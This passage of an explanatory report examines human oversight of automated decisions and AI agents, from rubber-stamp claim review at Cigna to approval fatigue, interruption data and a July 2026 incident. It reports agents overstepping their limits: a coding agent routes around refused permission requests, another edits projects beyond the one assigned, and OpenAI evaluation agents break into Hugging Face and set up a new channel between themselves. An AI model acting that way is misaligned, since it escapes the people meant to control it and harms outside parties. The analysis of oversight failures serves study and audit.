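| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of classifiable agents |
|---|---|---|
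| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The table covers the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. The other 82% of the 55,932 agents had posted too rarely to classify. Li also looked for the first agent to post on each of six themes that had attracted attention. None of these agents was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was unclear, and the study couldn't classify the other two.

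A security failure made it possible to test the method. The site went offline on 31 January and returned on 3 February with every agent's login reset. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the times given in the study are about 68 hours apart. If the method separates agents that people prompt from agents that run by themselves, the two groups should have returned at different rates.

They apparently did, but the study gives conflicting accounts of which came back first. In one passage, human-influenced agents returned first, based on the finding that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. In another, autonomous agents returned first because nobody had to reconnect them, and their share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Both sets of figures could be right, since they cover different periods,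 but the explanations contradict each other. The overall figure of 36.9% also doesn't match the 54.8% in the main result. Because the test counts either order as confirmation, it is weak support for the method.

The method has other weaknesses. Li had no posts of known origin to check it against, and timing was not significantly linked to promotional language or to the kind of account that owned the agent. A person can also write a script that posts at regular intervals. The agents Li called autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour cycle allows only six checks a day. Posting several times at each check would make the gaps very uneven, so many of these regular agents were probably following some other schedule, which a person may have written.

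An agent can also post irregularly without any prompting, if it decides at some checks that it has nothing to post. If it posted at random after half of its checks, its coefficient would be about 0.7, which counts as unclear. If it posted in bursts whenever the site was busy, the coefficient could exceed 1. The study is therefore good evidence that many agents didn't post on a steady cycle, but only a rough guide to how many had a person behind a particular post.

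The security firm Wiz had firmer evidence of human involvement because its researchers had seen the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* explains that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, so the larger number means little by itself. People could also post directly while posing as agents. Fortune (2026) adds that a Wiz researcher could edit any existing post, so the record of what agents wrote before the site fixed the flaw may be unreliable.

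Ownership was less concentrated among agents that actually posted or commented. Li identified 18,651 owner accounts, with an average of at most about three active agents each. But four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, almost all of them on a single day. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, but their comments were more varied than those of most accounts, which may mean there were several operators.

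Some people had real influence on Moltbook through the agents they owned. When an owner told an agent to announce a religion, it did, and a few such posts reached newspapers around the world. A small number of owners accounted for much of the activity. The site's membership officially included no humans, so it didn't show this influence.

The AI agents that Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* seem to have had little influence on each other. They hardly changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they dealt with, and no lasting leaders emerged. But the researchers assumed that no people took part, so owners' instructions may explain some of the resistance to change that they attribute to the agents.

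It's also unclear how far an owner's influence spread through a conversation. Li reports that the traces of human prompting halved in less than one round of replies. This estimate rests largely on length. Posts that people had apparently prompted averaged 119 words, while replies two levels down averaged 16. But a short reply can still take up the idea in a long post, so shorter replies don't show that the idea had lost its effect.

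### Steering through data and clicks

People who owned agents on Moltbook could at least see what their agents posted. Far more people affect AI systems without noticing, through what they write, buy and click. Heylighen, writing about search engines, treats this influence as a form of control, and its total effect is certainly large.

Each person's share of the influence, however, is tiny. Suppose a video site will promote either a cookery channel or a gossip channel tomorrow, depending on which gets more clicks today from 1,000,001 users. Together, the users decide the result completely, but one user's click changes it only if the other million split exactly evenly. If each of them is equally likely to click on either channel, the chance of an even split is about 1 in 1,250. If each has a 51% chance of choosing gossip, it is less than 1 in 10^80.

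Each voter in an election also has only a tiny share in the result, yet few people would conclude that voters have no say in who governs, so a tiny share doesn't refute the argument. The more serious difference is that voters choose between possible results and can campaign and organise for the one they want, whereas people who click are usually choosing only what to look at next.

Suppose every user of a recipe site wants its home page to show nine dinners and one cake. The cake has the most tempting photograph, so most people open it first. Software that ranks recipes by clicks replaces the least popular dinner with another cake, and repeats this until the page shows ten cakes. The users' clicks determined what the page shows, even though none of them wanted ten cakes.

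The colouring puzzle shows that sensible individual choices can leave a group's problem unsolved even when everyone wants the same result. In one game that Shirado and Christakis describe, no player could improve their own position after 105 seconds, but the network still had a conflict. Ten of the 30 groups without bots ran out of time, although every puzzle had a solution.

To test whether a group steers through its data, we can apply the formula for real influence to the group as a whole:

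collective influence = P(result | most members want it) − P(result | most members don't want it)

On the recipe site, the page fills with cakes as long as users keep opening them, whether or not most users want that. Their collective influence over the mix of recipes is therefore zero, even though their clicks cause all of it. The site's engineers could change the page within a minute by allowing only one cake. A real site could estimate its users' influence by asking a random sample what they want to see and checking whether the page follows their answers or their clicks when the two differ.

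People can have real influence through the data they contribute if the system that combines it preserves what they meant. The physicians in Zöller and colleagues' study contributed only data and never saw the merged lists, but each answer was a judgement about a particular patient and raised the score of the diagnosis it named. Similarly, the people who rate Community Notes know they are judging whether a note is helpful. In both cases, the designers decided what to ask and how to combine the answers.

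People without a say in that design would have to act together, as strikers do. For example, the recipe site's users could bring back the dinner recipes by all ignoring the cake recipes for a week.

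## When required human review becomes a formality

In many places, the law already requires a person to review automated decisions. But it is much easier to make reviewers sign off on a decision than to make them consider it carefully. The result may be *rubber-stamp oversight*, review that formally meets the requirement but almost never changes an outcome that should be changed.

### What the law requires

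Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as a loan refusal might. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or that the person explicitly consents to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, present their case and contest the decision.

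The article's weak point is the word "solely". If any human involvement exempted a decision from the article, a lender could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm".

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made it harder to pass off a decision as human when it relies heavily on an automated score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts, and supplied them to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only an outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. But banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

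In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether the automated step was decisive, even if a person had full authority to decide otherwise. Unlike the formula for influence, this test takes account of whether the loan officer ever decides differently.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Under Article 14, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems, called deployers, to choose overseers with the necessary competence,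 training and authority, and to support them.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

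A newer California law covers discipline and dismissal at work. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the worker in writing that this happened. The employer may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system for a decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

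National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags a worker for chronic absence. The worker's file shows that they were on legally protected leave, so the employer may not use the flag. But the law lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with either the data behind the output or other relevant information. A reviewer who checked only the timecards would confirm the absences and miss the reason for them.

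The law also does not define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. Workers cannot sue directly under the law, although they may try to use another California statute. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review costs $50 in staff time, an employer considering only this penalty would save money by skipping the review unless the chance of paying the penalty was above 10%. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which might change that calculation. In 2025, the governor vetoed a broader bill that would also have covered hiring and promotion.

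### Green's case against oversight rules

Rules like these assume that people can do what the rules require. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and concluded that this assumption is mostly false. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

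Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage token human review and don't affect the many public systems where a person already makes the final decision. Letting people overrule the system gives them more influence, but they often use that discretion badly. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges erred in the other direction, regularly overruling recommendations to release defendants before trial and so detaining more people.

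The documents that call for "meaningful" review do not define it precisely. Green finds three common elements in them: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information. But people who can disagree often do so in the wrong cases, explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and automation bias persists even after training.

Some of the guidance also treats a reviewer who agrees with the algorithm too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. An organisation could satisfy that test by rejecting a few cases at random. Green responds that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

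Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The court relied on the judges' discretion to guard against errors, and it upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green observes that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

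Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the human reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation and the technology companies blamed the people using their system. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Careful investigators could have discarded many of those false matches, but the decision to use such an error-prone system was not theirs.

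If both of Green's objections are right, adding a person will make an algorithm easier to accept without improving its decisions. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich that found roughly this. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, and could choose advice from an algorithm or a person. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew that they were equally accurate on average.

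When students had to accept the algorithm's advice unchanged, they chose to use it 66% of the time. When they could adjust the advice, that share rose by 7 percentage points and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones.

The experiment only partly supports Green. The students were choosing advice for themselves, whereas he is concerned with governments and the public accepting algorithms that affect other people. The students also had little information to help them spot a bad estimate.

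Green does not want governments to hand decisions to algorithms instead. He proposes that an agency justify each algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human review works, and wait for public approval. People would then influence whether the system runs, even if they could not reliably correct its individual decisions. Most of his evidence shows that review fails when organisations simply assume it will work. He accepts that better designs may help and that it is unclear how much.

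### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this for some cheaper tests and treatments. A system called PXDX checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those Cigna accepted for the procedure. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the system flagged the claim and a Cigna doctor signed the refusal in a batch with others. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 refusals.

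Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work for all the doctors combined. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

The process existed to save money. Processing a conventional refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims were worth, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. Signing in bulk removed most of that cost. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that it would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. Requiring doctors to read each file would therefore have protected some patients even if the doctors always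 agreed with the list, because many refusals would not have been worth the expense.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe PXDX as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In court, Cigna has argued that the lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

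At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of one lawsuit against Cigna proceed. He allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but let the patients amend them. A filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) shows that the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026.

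The published figures do not show how many refusals were wrong, and the list may have been right in most cases. But a doctor who does not open the file cannot find the exceptions, so the people who wrote the list had nearly all the influence.

### Poland's job centres

Poland's job centres gave their staff a clearer chance to disagree. From 2014, a program used personal data and interview answers to sort unemployed people into three categories. The category determined what help they could get, but clerks could change the category. Jędrzej Niklas, who had studied the system with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, wrote for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. He attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and belief that the process was objective.

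A low override rate doesn't prove that the clerks missed errors, since the program may have made few. But it does limit how many they can have corrected:

highest possible catch rate = override rate / error rate

An auditor needs the program's error rate to know how worrying the clerks' record is. If clerks changed the category of 1% of people, they corrected at most a tenth of the errors if the program was wrong about 10% of people, and at most half if it was wrong about 2%. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis in 2018.

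### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program calculated from county records. If the program predicted an especially high risk that the child would end up in care, it marked the case for mandatory investigation. The worker then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

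The county later found that a technical fault had given the program some wrong inputs, including zeros in place of the correct entries, so workers had seen wrong scores in some real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

| What the worker saw | What the score should have been | Share of cases investigated |
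|---|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| A mark for mandatory investigation | All marked cases, right or wrong | 66% |
| A mark for mandatory investigation | Too low for the mark | 57% |

In the first two rows, the workers saw similar scores but made very different decisions, so they must have been using other information. Later visits to the families supported their judgement. Among the families with scores of 11 to 15 that workers sent for investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

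The workers paid some attention to the program. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory mark based on the correct figures, the share investigated rose from 58% before the program to 71% after it began.

They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. More than half of the cases that the program marked by mistake still led to an investigation, a rate only 9 percentage points below that for all marked cases. These errors also matter, because an unnecessary investigation can distress a family.

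The fault was also unusually easy to work around, because workers could look up the correct records that the program had misread. If the program had read the records correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion, they might have helped much less. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differed from the one the program should have shown, whether or not it was wrong about the child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could consult the call and the original records, had time to do so, had learned to decide without a score, and could disagree with the score. The study could not test which of these conditions mattered most. Experience from before the program may be the hardest to preserve, because workers hired later will have learned the job with a score on the screen.

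The ETH students had only a short profile, and Cigna's doctors reportedly saw no patient file, so neither group had much chance of spotting an unusual case. The Polish clerks could talk to the person in front of them, but they rarely changed the category. This suggests that information is not enough if people have no time to use it or fear the consequences.

### What review is for besides accuracy

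A defender of human review can accept most of Green's evidence and still want a person involved. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can respond, receive a reason that addresses those circumstances, and know who is responsible. Green recognises these motives, noting that policymakers appeal to human dignity, that automated decisions can threaten due process, and that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context.

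This is a good reason to have a person consider the case, and it could justify human review even if the results are slightly less accurate. But it doesn't justify review that is only a formality. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds does nothing for a patient's dignity, and the signature may mislead the patient into thinking somebody read the file.

Appeals can repair some of the damage, but only for people who file them. Nick van Terheyden, one of the patients in ProPublica's report, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

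But van Terheyden is a physician and was unusually persistent. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand without anyone having looked at the patient's file.

Accountability is the hardest of these purposes to achieve by adding a reviewer. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, a rushed, uninformed reviewer would not be morally responsible. If the law holds that person accountable anyway, the managers who set the pace have less reason to change it. At Cigna, accountability would have to extend to the people who designed the list and decided that doctors could sign in bulk.

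### Why awareness of bias is hard to enforce

The AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias could itself become a formality. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat it as a duty to notify, which they would satisfy by including a paragraph in the instructions. They argue this reading is wrong because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But a regulator who agreed with them would still have to prove a violation.

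Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely shows what caused it. An overseer who approved a wrong recommendation may have deferred to the machine, or may have considered the evidence and made the same mistake. Telling the two apart usually requires observing many decisions, and experiments that recreate the working conditions are expensive.

The regulator also needs to know what the right decision was, which people may dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men to an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer who lets the result stand may be deferring to the machine or may reasonably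 think the numbers are too small to show unfairness. European discrimination law also relies more on context than on a fixed percentage.

The Act places the explicit duty on providers, while deployers control much of what causes the bias. A provider can improve the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must review. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's duty to choose and support competent overseers should include making them aware of the bias.

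Some systems may be exempt from these duties. A provider can decide for itself that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for example because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. But if people defer to the system, its output may determine the outcome whatever the provider intended.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the most practical evidence for now comes from having an expert examine people's working conditions, including the time stamps on their decisions. An auditor can do this without proving what anyone was thinking.

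### Signs an auditor can check

The cases suggest five things to check.

| | Cigna | Polish job centres | Allegheny hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds on average | Too little, according to Niklas | Enough to consult the records |
| Information beyond the machine's result | No patient file, according to former staff | The interview | The call and the county's records |
| Authority to refuse | Not reported | Yes | Yes, with a supervisor's approval in marked cases |
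| Cost of refusing | Not reported, but monthly scorecards tracked each doctor's speed | Fear of repercussions | The extra approval |
| Results on known errors | None published | None published | Better on scores that were too low than on those that were too high |

To check how long reviewers spend on each case, an auditor should ask for the time stamp of every decision, since an average can hide a few long reviews among thousands of instant ones. If 50 refusals have the same time stamp, they probably weren't reviewed individually. The auditor can also time how long a competent person needs just to read the material, and compare that with the recorded review times. Long times are less conclusive than short ones, because a reviewer may leave a case open during lunch.

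Access logs show whether reviewers opened any information beyond the score. An auditor can check whether that information affected their decisions by comparing cases with the same score, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. If the decisions don't vary with relevant facts that the score missed, the reviewers are probably adding little.

**Authority to refuse** may exist in a job description but not in practice. The auditor should follow a sample of refusals to their final outcomes to see whether anyone reversed them, as head office did at the second bank. If there are no refusals, the auditor can arrange one with a fictitious case.

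The **burden of refusing** includes extra forms, awkward conversations with a supervisor and missed targets. Suppose a reviewer must finish 400 cases in a 480-minute shift. Approving a case takes 1 minute, and refusing one takes 11 because of the paperwork. Approving everything would take 400 minutes, leaving time for 8 refusals at 10 extra minutes each. If the machine makes 20 errors in those cases, even a perfect reviewer can stop only 8 without missing the target. An auditor can calculate this before watching anyone work. Some extra burden is tolerable, since Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a marked case without an investigation and still closed about a third of them that way.

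The most direct evidence comes from planted errors. An insurer's auditor, for example, could add fictitious claims that look unjustified from their diagnosis codes but are clearly justified in the file. Even a small test can show that review is a formality, because a reviewer who normally catches half of such errors has less than one chance in a thousand of missing ten in a row. Speed alone is no reason to object if a reviewer reliably stops planted errors without refusing many sound cases.

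Planted errors can test only decisions that have a right answer. When a review is meant to give someone a hearing, the auditor should also read a sample of the written reasons and check whether they respond to what the person said.

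## Overseeing AI agents: approving, interrupting and setting rules

Claims reviewers and hotline workers do jobs that somebody else designed, but people who use AI agents often have to decide for themselves how to oversee them. Suppose a small charity asks an agent to merge duplicate entries in its donor list and email everyone whose bank card has expired. The manager could approve each of the agent's actions, perhaps 400 in an afternoon, or approve a five-step plan before the agent starts. She could also watch it work and interrupt if something looks wrong, or write rules beforehand, such as a ban on deleting records and a limit of 50 emails an hour.

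| Role | What the manager decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Whether this email goes out | She stops reading after the first hundred requests |
| Approving a plan | Whether to email these donors at all | The plan leaves out a detail that matters |
| Watching and interrupting | When to stop or redirect the agent | She notices too late |
| Writing rules in advance | What the agent may never do | The rules miss something she did not foresee |

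People often combine these roles. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it, monitored it and reviewed the result. They valued efficient oversight over perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

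For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. About 69% of those surveyed said they interrupt or redirect agents, 52% said they check the result at the end, and 50% said they set limits in advance. But 40% also said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

### Approving each action

A person who must approve every action can block any of them, but approval fatigue can make their influence weaker than it appears. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares software that sends a reviewer five actions a day with software that sends 500. Each routine request uses some of the reviewer's limited attention, which a dangerous request may need later. Mitchell and colleagues add that users have to supervise the agent while trying to do their own work. Zhong and colleagues found that prompts that don't show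 an action's effects make the problem worse.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports the largest test so far, in which users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic has an interest in the result. Most of the prompts probably concerned safe commands, as the company acknowledges.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to see whether people stop dangerous commands. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the AI agent appeared to request approval for a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

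The company ran the same commands past *auto mode*, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's figures are enough to work out how often the testers and the software agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
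| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The software missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those. Using both checks together would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, although the testers might have added more if they had been less tired.

Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. A week later it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, and an update of 22 October extended the change to most Claude apps. It also advertises that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. This doesn't make the results wrong, but outsiders have not repeated the test.

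The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work, though people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the software refused, so nobody can calculate how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Testers who clicked through prompts fastest would have reached 50 prompts soonest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random.

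Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

Still, the testers' low catch rate fits how practitioners describe their own reviewing. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with a three-hour deadline he would read nothing, test the result once and ship it.

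Even a refusal may not change the outcome, because agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task. After another interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, it stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether it was still keeping to the limit he had meant to set. Like the loan officer whose refusals head office reversed, he could block a step but had little influence over the final result. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

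### Approving a plan

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, since users review a plan once, in ordinary language, before much work has been done.

But a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan covers 16 actions and a user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%. Users could therefore reject plans at Anthropic's reported rate without paying more attention than they pay to single actions. The 39% also doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, because they may reject a good plan after changing their minds or to add a request.

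The figure does show that people use plans to change what an agent does, which is the purpose of the role. At the charity, the manager could strike the emails from the plan in a few seconds. Approving each email would take her all afternoon and give her no better chance to question whether to send them at all.

The plan might list only "merge duplicate entries", however, and not show that the agent will treat a father and son with the same name as one donor. Agents may also do more than the person intended. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed. To catch such problems, someone has to compare the work with the plan while there is still time to correct it. The manager could ask to see the first 20 merges before the agent continues, so that a misunderstanding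 doesn't spread through the whole list.

### Watching and interrupting

People who stop approving each of an AI agent's actions may still be watching it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had completed 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

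Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Among Anthropic's own staff, however, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users have shifted from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when something needs correcting. On this view, a person can oversee an agent well without approving each action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

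A more sceptical reading is that people are withdrawing from oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the result as experienced users giving the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. If an agent takes 20 actions per turn, someone who approves every action makes 2,000 decisions over 100 turns, while an experienced user who has turned approval off interrupts about 9 times. Those 9 interruptions may be more useful than 2,000 reflexive approvals, but only if they come in the turns that were going wrong.

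Users often interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users a more trusting group.

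The drop in interventions by Anthropic's staff is equally ambiguous. Suppose each intervention corrects one mistake. If the average session had 10 mistakes in August and 5 in December, staff corrected 54% of them in August and 66% in December, so their oversight improved. If the average session still had 10 mistakes in December, they corrected only 33%. The higher success rate suggests that the agent made fewer mistakes, but Anthropic doesn't report how many it made.

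One result from the same study supports the sceptics' view. When Anthropic's business customers gave agents the simplest tasks, 87% of tool uses showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits because Claude, which classified the tool uses, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People seem to be least involved in the work that is hardest to check, although approving each step also becomes less practical as tasks get longer.

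Both readings probably describe some users. To find out which is more common, researchers could plant errors in sessions that run without approval. They should also include sessions outside programming, because developers can run code to see whether it works, but a lawyer may have to repeat much of an agent's research to check it.

An interruption also has to come before the harm is permanent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its business customers' tool uses were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But at this rate, an agent that uses tools 1,000 times would take about 8 irreversible actions, and the person watching would have to recognise each one before it happened.

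### How people discovered the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff could stop these agents at any time. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account of its response, the *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which is based on a talk by the company.

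| Date in July | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| 4 | Activity by the agents overloads an internal system and causes an outage. OpenAI's staff repair the system and revoke credentials |
| 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face. OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
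| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI's staff to unusual activity on their own systems, which they do not yet connect with Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved |

OpenAI thus took nine days from the start of the attack to find out that its own agents might be responsible. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the company took roughly ten days to confirm this to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced it publicly on 21 July. According to Willison, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, a day before the date given in its own report.

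Almost all of this time passed before staff noticed and understood what was happening. They stopped the evaluation soon after looking into the alert of 19 July, so a faster off switch would have saved very little time. The alert also concerned activity other than the break-in. OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in only when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.

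According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face found the intrusion first, largely by using its own AI. OpenAI's staff had an earlier warning from the outage of 4 July. They fixed the problem, but within four days the agents had found a new way to communicate with each other. A single incident can't show how often such things go unnoticed. But even with security specialists and monitoring tools that the charity's manager would not have, OpenAI could not intervene for nine days.

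### Writing rules in advance

If people can't keep up with an agent, they could make the important decisions before it starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that someone who shapes the conditions under which an agent acts still has causal influence over what it does. The exchange's safeguard in the Flash Crash worked this way. But exchanges employ specialists to design such rules, while most people who use agents will have to write their own.

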